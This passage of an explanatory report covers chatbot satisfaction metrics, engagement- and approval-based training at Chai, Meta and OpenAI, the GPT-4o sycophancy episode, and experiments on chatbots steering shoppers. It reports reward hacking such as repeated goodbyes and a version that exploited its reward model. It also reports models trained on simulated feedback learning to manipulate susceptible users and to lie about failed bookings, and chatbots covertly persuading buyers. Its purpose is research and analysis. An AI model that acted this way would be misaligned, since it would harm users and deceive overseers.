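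A short answer may please one user and disappoint another, and some users rate more generously than others. The researchers therefore gave their evaluator a summary of each user's past ratings, including what distinguished the replies that user rated three from those they rated four. The correlation rose to 0.36. Reusing the user's rating of a similar earlier reply achieved 0.33, which suggests that much of the improvement came from knowing how generously each person rates. The full summary had a larger advantage in identifying replies that left users dissatisfied, where its F1 was 37, compared with 24 for reused ratings and 30 for SPUR-style scoring.

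These results may understate what current systems can do. The main comparison used a small model, and a stronger one reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. SPUR-style scoring also produced only two possible ratings, which limits its correlation with a five-point scale. The participants were Chinese speakers, many of them students, and planning a holiday depends more on taste than getting a refund does.

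Estimates for customer service are better. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored how satisfied customers were overall and with the agent, the outcome and the product, and how much effort they had to make. Its overall scores correlated at about 0.65 with the ratings customers gave at the end of the chat, accounting for about 42% of the variation in ratings. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which covers 70,000 support conversations, reports a correlation of 0.47 for predicted satisfaction and 0.36 for sentiment. Sentiment analysis did worse mainly because it raised false alarms. Customers who sound annoyed about a broken product may still be pleased with the help.

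Some other figures sound more impressive than these correlations but can mislead when most customers are satisfied. In the same support conversations, predicted satisfaction matched the customer's verdict 91% of the time when the only options were favourable and unfavourable. But most verdicts were favourable, so always guessing "favourable" would also have been right most of the time. *Testing the Testers* (2025) reports that one commercial platform's CSAT predictions for voice chatbots were off by 0.54 points on average. If every rating were a four or a five, always guessing 4.5 would be off by 0.5. *CAUSE* points out that standard datasets contain far more satisfied than dissatisfied conversations, so good results on them reveal little about whether a method can spot unhappy customers.

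Better models may still misjudge satisfaction, because customers do not put everything they feel into words. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) had language models predict people's ratings from their written survey comments. Agreement between predicted and actual ratings varied more than twenty times as much between different kinds of comment as between the capable model configurations. The study recommends using predicted ratings alongside survey scores, not in place of them.

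### Silent customers, polite customers and late consequences

People who rate a conversation are not a random sample. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, customers who never answered surveys had an average estimated satisfaction of 2.91, compared with 3.62 for those who did. With those averages, if 10% of a company's customers answered, its survey would show 3.62, while the average for all customers would be 2.98. Nobody can check the estimate for the customers who never answered, because they gave no ratings. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust a high customer satisfaction (CSAT) score when the response rate is low.

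When Lin and colleagues ran two of their criteria on a week of live Copilot traffic, users gave relatively more positive feedback through the buttons and more negative feedback in their messages. An operator that counted only clicks would therefore estimate higher satisfaction than one that read the messages.

Thanks are particularly hard to interpret. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user's chosen dates are unavailable, and the user declines an offer to check other dates, says thank you and leaves. PRAISE classifies the message as satisfied, with the thank-you as the strongest reason. The user may have been content to give up, but the request had failed. Having people check a model's labels does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), model scores matched the researchers' manual review in over 87% of cases, but the researchers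 also treated gratitude as a sign of satisfaction.

Users also send all their ratings and messages in a chat before the advice has had its consequences. The woman with the broken pump thanks the chatbot before the engineer arrives, and she may never read her guarantee. Nam and colleagues note that a developer can likewise be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. Users have even given favourable ratings to conversations that appeared to weaken their autonomy.

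More accurate satisfaction estimates would not reveal the error, because the woman was satisfied. To find it, the shop would have to compare the chatbot's answer with its guarantee terms, or ask her after the repair what she had paid.

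## What happened when chatbots were trained on engagement and approval

Chai, Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots to keep people talking or to win their approval, and have published some of the results. The measure they chose usually went up. The side effects depended on what the company rewarded and how heavily, and ranged from needless goodbyes to flattery so strong that OpenAI withdrew the model within days. Researchers have also trained models on simulated users, which let them look for harms that would be unethical to provoke in real people.

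### Rewarding longer conversations

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai made the chatbot in its companion app more engaging. They assumed that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often, so they mainly measured engagement by mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session.

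The chatbot used GPT-J, a small, freely available language model. Chai had trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The company then left this model alone and added a second one to choose among its replies:

1. **Labelling.** Chai took past conversations and marked the chatbot's last K replies as unengaging (0) and all earlier ones as engaging (1), on the theory that the last few replies had lost the user.
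2. **Training.** A reward model learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how likely a reply was to be engaging.
3. **Selection.** For each new message, the chatbot wrote N possible replies, usually four, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies and K = 2, only the first eight count as engaging. This definition comes from the paper's written description, because the printed formula puts one reply in both groups.

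These labels are free because no one has to read the conversations, but they count every user who leaves as bored, even if the last reply had answered their question or wished them good night.

Chai tested its reward models on live users, comparing the chatbot with and without each one. A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies lengthened conversations by 51%. The paper's summary gives the largest gain as 70%, but the text doesn't identify the experiment behind it. Ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times the size added about five. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14%, but took four times as much computation. It also risked slowing the chatbot down, and an extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

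Chai also tried other labels. Its users could press a button to get a different reply, which suggests that the first one disappointed them. In a thirty-day test, the company assigned new users, at least 10,000 per group, to a chatbot with no reward model or to one of three versions:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
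| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Conversation length was a poor guide even to retention, Chai's own commercial goal. The version trained to avoid disappointing replies barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as the version trained to prolong them. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

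Chai reported the retention gains only in relative terms and did not publish the underlying rates. If 10 of every 100 new users had still been active after a month, a 30% improvement would raise that number to 13. The paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of several results.

A more important limitation is that Chai left conversations of more than 100 messages out of its averages. Half of all conversations on the app ended within ten messages, but one in a thousand ran to more than 5,000, and a few of those could have changed the result of any test. Excluding long conversations was statistically sensible, but it also removed the ones in which compulsive use is most likely. Chai did not measure users' wellbeing, so the extra users who stayed may have enjoyed the company or developed a habit they did not want.

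### Rewarding hearts

Meta tried to reward approval more directly. Users of its general assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart emoji. Although only about 0.1% of replies get one, Meta chose this signal because its traffic is large enough to supply plenty of hearts, their meaning is clear, and they correlate with retention, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). New users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

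That analysis adjusted for how many messages people sent on the first day, but it could not show that hearts cause people to stay. Someone who already likes the assistant will probably both give more hearts and come back more often.

Meta trained a reward model on a million past replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would receive one. It then tested the model on ten earlier versions of the assistant and found a correlation of 0.95 between each version's average predicted score and the change in hearts when users tried it. Before releasing a new version, Meta could therefore predict fairly reliably whether users would like it better. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to get hearts, and a reward model that ranks ordinary replies well can still give inaccurate scores to replies from an assistant trained to raise those scores.

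To train the assistant, Meta combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which it had built from the judgements of paid annotators. It kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. In a simplified form, with w for the weight on hearts and "love" for the predicted chance of getting one:

Score = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × love

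Meta's actual procedure applied each reward to a separate set of prompts, but the sum illustrates what the weight does. Suppose that the assistant could give either of two replies, with these invented scores:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Love | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.890 |
| Reply 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.782 | 0.842 | 0.962 |

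Without hearts, reply 1 leads by 0.048. Giving hearts a weight of w closes that gap by 0.4w, so the two replies tie at w = 0.12. Above that, training favours reply 2, the less helpful reply. Other pairs of replies would switch at other weights. A small weight changes the outcome only when two replies are almost equally helpful, while a larger one also changes it when one reply is clearly more helpful.

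Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two tuned versions. The replies did not get longer, but they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

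The 28% increase raised the number of hearts from 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. To get those 280 extra hearts, Meta accepted a lower average helpfulness score across the test prompts, including those from people who never give hearts. The smaller increase of 9.7% is less certain than it looks because Han and colleagues calculated its margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person. Even with that assumption, the result was only just statistically significant.

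### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to track. Meta AI's users often gave a heart at the end of a good conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The reward model learned this correlation, so training the assistant to score well on that model made it say goodbye more often.

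One user greeted the assistant, and a tuned version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye, and repeated this after each further message.

Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user said their day was going badly, the original ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while a tuned version ended with encouragement and a list of places to find support.

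Approval and engagement therefore conflicted, since Meta's labels rewarded a farewell that ended the conversation and Chai's would have penalised it. An operator that wanted longer sessions would have had a commercial reason to fix the problem, and Han and colleagues worried about its effect on long-term engagement. Whether such a farewell is a problem for users depends on the conversation. Someone who has their answer may be glad that the assistant has stopped asking how else it can help, but someone who wanted to talk about a bad day may not be.

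Han and colleagues limited the hacking by choosing the lower weight. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which would still permit a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation.

### Fifteen rounds of training for engagement

Meta also runs AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 successive versions of the model behind them, explicitly to increase engagement. The main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

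Meta tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured breadth, which is how regularly the average user was active, and depth, which is how much people used the characters if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The depth figures leave out people who did not use the characters that week, so a version that put off casual users could raise average depth without anyone talking more.

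The model also improved in some respects as it was trained for engagement. It became much better at staying in character and refused fewer harmless requests, partly because annotators were also correcting its failures in both areas. The share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. But one early version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the general model Meta had started from, a drop that may not matter much for a chatbot that plays characters.

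Version 12 was the exception among the eight. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 71% of the time, compared with a normal range of 50% to 65%. But with real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, producing replies unlike those the reward model had been trained on. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

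This safeguard protects engagement, the same measure that revealed the problem to Meta. Version 12 would have passed if its tricks had kept people talking. The study does not report any measure of whether users were better or worse off.

Meta also decided not to train its characters directly on predicted thumbs-up, and its reasons help to explain the hearts experiment. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the full answer that followed, so the signal favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when both sides were exchanging compliments. Some kinds of conversation attracted more positive reactions than others, so a reward model could score well by recognising a romantic role-play, whatever the quality of the reply. Meta used the predictions only to help select training examples.

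Correcting a reward model does not always correct the chatbot. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that the model could not favour replies with emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the conversation.

### Simulated users who reward harm

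Unlike these company studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) measured manipulation, using simulated users. Micah Carroll, one of its two lead researchers, also led the theoretical work on Alice and Bob, whose preferences an AI system could change to make them easier to satisfy.

The researchers began with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. It talked to users played by other language models, which then rated its replies. The researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, then repeated the process with the new model. They used four settings where they expected trouble:

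| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for something harmful that they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | Good experiences after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
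| Discussing politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of Llama 3 8B.

The booking case is the closest to ordinary customer service. The customer cannot see that the booking system has returned an error, and gives a rating before trying to board the plane. The chatbot therefore gets a better rating for saying the booking went through than for reporting the error. The woman with the broken pump was in the same position, although her chatbot had made a mistake rather than lied.

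### Finding the two in a hundred

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic, especially for someone discussing a personal problem, because many people would rather hear a difficult truth than have a chatbot encourage them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with two groups. They had one group, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, reward harmful encouragement, and the other, described as independent, reward good advice.

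Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have pleased only two users in every hundred, and encouraging nobody would have pleased 98, so the model could please them all only by telling the groups apart. It also learned to do this when other details distinguished the groups, so it did not need to be told who was gullible.

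This kind of harm is difficult to find. If 2% of users were susceptible, average satisfaction would be excellent, and a random sample of 50 conversations would contain one bad one on average. With that share of susceptible users, the trained model scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect, even when the safe examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

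The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This filter often helped, but none of the versions they tried was reliably best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk customers out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful, and a human supervisor would be too.

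The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, so this does not prove what drove the advice. But a supervisor who read the reasoning could still be reassured by it.

### How far the simulations apply to real users

The experiment shows that training on user ratings can teach a model to manipulate people selectively, without anyone intending it. It did not measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots. The researchers chose the settings and decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call one of their four set-ups unrealistic. Meta and OpenAI combine users' reactions with other rewards, which can limit some of these tendencies.

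Williams and colleagues reply that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful responses. A minority that size seems likely for some kinds of harm. It is harder to know whether a chatbot could recognise these users as easily as the simulated ones, whose descriptions the researchers wrote to be distinct. But a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has more clues to go on.

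Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In an experiment by Wen and others, training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that worked on people in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can adapt its tricks to each user.

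*PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users also behave differently from people in conversations with chatbots. Simulated users became highly sycophantic towards the chatbot as soon as it had replied, and grew more so as the conversation went on, while people became only slightly more sycophantic. When the user was a person, more sycophancy from either the user or the chatbot predicted more from the other in the next turn. With simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so.

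Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people approve of what a chatbot tells them, but miss how flattery builds up over a long conversation. Most conversations in the manipulation experiment lasted one or two exchanges, so the exaggeration is probably the bigger concern there. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much.

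### The GPT-4o update

Five months after the manipulation experiment appeared, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

The update combined the reward for users' thumbs-up ratings with more recent data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a new reward can weaken the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In the formula for Meta's assistant, adding hearts at a weight of 0.3 gives them 23% of the total weight and reduces helpfulness's share from 70%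 to 54%.

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed OpenAI's decision to release the update. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH had also passed OpenAI's tests of intelligence and safety.

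OpenAI overrode the doubts of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone in favour of these results. The team thought that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI gave a slightly different account, writing that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

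OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published rules for ChatGPT discouraged sycophancy and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, the testers' only evidence against the favourable numbers was their own impression.

OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025, and complaints began immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update.

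Users liked HH in the trial but ridiculed it after the release. One possible explanation is that the loudest critics were not typical, and most people did prefer it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and a failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests another explanation, that a compliment may earn a thumbs-up the first time but become irritating by the tenth. OpenAI has not published the data that would show which explanation is right.

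OpenAI has not published figures on how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI wrote more cautiously that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that rewarding approval changes how a chatbot behaves, because its three versions differed only in one weight. The GPT-4o episode does show that a large company with extensive tests can notice a problem, doubt its own testers and release the model anyway.

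### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. After three more days of investigation, it made more specific commitments. It would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behavioural faults as a reason to stop a launch, even when the results from users were good. It would also announce even small updates and consider letting volunteers try new versions first.

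After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its staff called GG, but this did not end the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until August, when GPT-5 replaced it. The new model was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

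### Usage targets after the withdrawal

In August 2025, OpenAI published a policy of not measuring ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. That policy would not have stopped the April update, because one result in HH's favour was that people were more likely to come back daily. An operator can ignore session length and still reward flattery if flattery brings people back.

According to four employees, ChatGPT head Nick Turley told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

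In a December memo, Altman told staff to prioritise improving ChatGPT over side projects. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he also called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told them that these signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using the signals and could now get the benefits.

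ziyunli, in personal notes on the article, quotes further passages about where the signals came from. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies, millions of times a day, and recorded which one they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices did not do much better on its internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results.

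Most of this reporting relies on unnamed employees, and a target for daily users does not show how OpenAI tried to meet it. The company could have attracted people with faster or more accurate answers. It missed a separate goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still talked to it every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Some protested that its successor, GPT-5.2, did not understand them in the same way. One wrote that every model can say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

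## Experiments on chatbots that steer purchases

Operators can instruct a chatbot to promote a product without having to train it to do so. Several research groups have tested how shoppers respond by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing what they chose.

The experiments give strong evidence that instructing a chatbot to persuade shoppers changes which products they choose. There is much less evidence that shopping by chat changes their choices without such an instruction. Whether persuaded shoppers end up worse off depends on what they are buying.

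### Choosing an eBook

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40, but participants did not have to pay for their book.

A fifth of the books on display were sponsored. Software picked them at random, so they were no better on average than the others, and people who ignored the sponsorship would choose one about 20% of the time. The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

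- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed sponsored books at the top of the results, without a label.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot suggested five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the shop looked the same, but the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** participants also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one.
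- **Covert persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Each chatbot used one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any books being promoted and, if so, which ones. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider.

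| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any promotion | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
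| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed nothing score zero.

### The effect of chat and the effect of persuasion

When a neutral chatbot replaced the search page, the share of people choosing a sponsored book rose by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 13, so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect. The search page also displayed the books differently from the chatbot, listing ten at a time with two sponsored ones at the top.

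Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share from 26.8% to 61.2%, with the same interface, models and catalogue. All five models had similar effects.

An earlier experiment also found that a chatbot's instructions affect people's choices. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a chatbot for ten minutes. When the researchers told the chatbot to favour *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of people chose that novel, compared with 34% when they told it to favour *Kafka on the Shore*, a difference of 36 percentage points.

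This experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and people only said which book they would buy. The steering was weaker than in the eBook shop. Overall, 68% of people chose the book that the chatbot favoured, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers used an older model, told it not to lie, and told participants that it served a seller.

The best evidence that chat can affect shoppers without any sales instruction comes from an experiment that Zac and Gal describe in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The experiment is part of their working paper *The price of advice*. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more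 expensive items. People with a chatbot spent more than those without one, and the increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average.

That version told someone looking for a black T-shirt, for example, that there were several under €15, "but… hear me out", and suggested investing a little more in one that would last. The ordinary chatbots had no such instructions. Zac and Gal attribute part of the effect to the products that chatbots show people. Amazon's search favours bestsellers, while chatbots favour established brands, which tend to cost more.

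This may explain why the neutral chatbot in the eBook shop made so little difference. It searched the same catalogue with the same software as the search page, so it had less room to favour well-known titles. If that is right, ordinary chatbots raise spending mainly by suggesting different products, and a shop could change that effect by changing what the chatbot searches. However, the groups in the clothing experiment averaged only 66 people, so its estimates are probably imprecise.

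### How the chatbots promoted the books

Salvi and his co-authors also studied how the chatbots persuaded people. Two researchers read samples of the conversations and identified eleven techniques, six for promoting a book and five for putting people off one. The team then used three language models to search all 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots for these techniques, and counted a technique only if all three models found it. The results agreed closely with human coding.

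Suppose a reader asks for a detective novel. The chatbot might call the sponsored book a gripping masterpiece and explain at length why it suits someone who loved her last three choices. It might describe one rival as "a police procedural set in Oslo" and warn that another starts slowly. This example is invented, but it combines the main techniques:

| Technique | Which books it was used on more | Difference in use | Associated rise in sponsored choices |
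|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings | Rivals | 55 points | 20.9 points |
| Flat, minimal description | Rivals | 42 points | 18.9 points |
| Links to the reader's own tastes | Sponsored | 65 points | 11.8 points |
| Superlatives and emotional language | Sponsored | 96 points | Not significant |
| Claims of acclaim that the catalogue could not confirm | Sponsored | 43 points | Not significant |
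| Appeals to popularity | Sponsored | 33 points | Not significant |

The figures for the use of each technique come from the ordinary persuasive chatbot, and the associations come from all three persuasive versions combined. Holding the other techniques constant, the last column compares a conversation in which the chatbot treated all books alike with one in which it used the technique on every rival and never on the sponsored book. For promotional techniques, the second conversation is one in which it used the technique on the sponsored book and never on a rival.

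Lukewarm treatment of rival books therefore predicted success better than praise of the sponsored one. It would also be hard to police, because a short, dull description contains nothing false. The chatbots seldom made claims that the catalogue contradicted, and such claims were only 3 points more common for sponsored books than for others.

However, these are associations, and the techniques may not have caused the choices. The researchers assigned the instruction to persuade at random, but the chatbot chose its techniques during the conversation, partly in response to what the reader wrote. If a reader says that she hates long books, the chatbot can honestly warn her about two long competing books, which she would have avoided anyway. Her conversation would then contain more warnings and be more likely to end with her choosing the sponsored book, even if the warnings had no effect.

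The result for praise has a different problem. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book and almost none of the rivals, so there were few conversations without this contrast to use as a comparison. Praise may therefore have been very effective without predicting which conversations succeeded. To find out which technique works better, researchers would have to instruct some chatbots to praise the sponsored book and others to criticise its rivals.

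Hiding the persuasion about halved its effect. With the covert chatbots, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with the openly persuasive chatbots and 20% expected by chance. The covert chatbots wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books than about rivals, compared with 67 more for the open ones, and they tailored their pitch to the reader less often. Differences in technique statistically account for 11.8 of the 20.5 percentage points between the two versions, although this calculation relies partly on the same associations.

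### Whether the eBook readers were worse off

The choice between the book and $1 tested whether people wanted what they had chosen. If the chatbots had merely pressured people into accepting books they did not want, more of those people should have taken the money. But between 30% and 39% of people kept their book in every version, and the differences were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction.

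The result is good evidence against a large drop in how much people valued their books. Compared with search, persuasion might have lowered the share who kept their book by up to 5 points or raised it by up to 14. But the test could miss smaller losses. If a reader values the sponsored book at $2 and would otherwise have chosen one she values at $4, she would keep either book rather than take $1, so the test would not detect her loss. She also decides whether to keep the book soon after a chatbot has praised it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which reports simulated tests of shopping chatbots, also distinguishes which product people select from how much they benefit.

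The design also kept any loss small, because the sponsored book was always one of the five best matches for the chatbot's search and so was usually a reasonable choice.

About 152 people in the ordinary persuasion group had kept their book. Once they were debriefed about what had happened, 26 of them, or about one in six, took the money instead, while five people switched from the money to the book. The search group showed no significant change. The books had not changed, so the people who gave theirs up may have been reacting to feeling manipulated. The drop in people keeping their book was just as large in the labelled group, who already knew about the sponsorship, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

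The shop would not have learned any of this from satisfaction ratings. People rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and the persuasive chatbot, and 3.85 with search. After using a chatbot, they were no more confident that their book suited them than after using search, and no more likely to expect to read it soon.

Researchers can measure a loss more directly by recording what people want before anyone tries to influence them. Schleef (2026) did this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, which did not test chatbots. When an algorithm served only the user's interests, people chose options with a higher expected value to them.

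### Losing money on a fund

Another way is to offer a product where the best choice doesn't depend on taste. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg at the University of Bayreuth asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index and differed only in their fees. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors and the others played advisers or banks.

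Each investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p, in each of six periods. The investor first decided how much to put into the index each time, and then chose a fund. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment but only 3% of the final value. If x is the amount invested each period:

Final value = (x − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

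Market growth is the same for both funds, so the other two terms decide which is better:

| Amount invested (x) | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

Fund A is better for investments of up to 66 units and fund B is better for larger ones, whatever the market does. Anyone who chooses the worse fund is certain to lose money.

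The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials. But in the experiment, they instructed it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Some investors talked to a chatbot with no stated affiliation, some talked to one that supposedly came from their bank, and some had a human adviser who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

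| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
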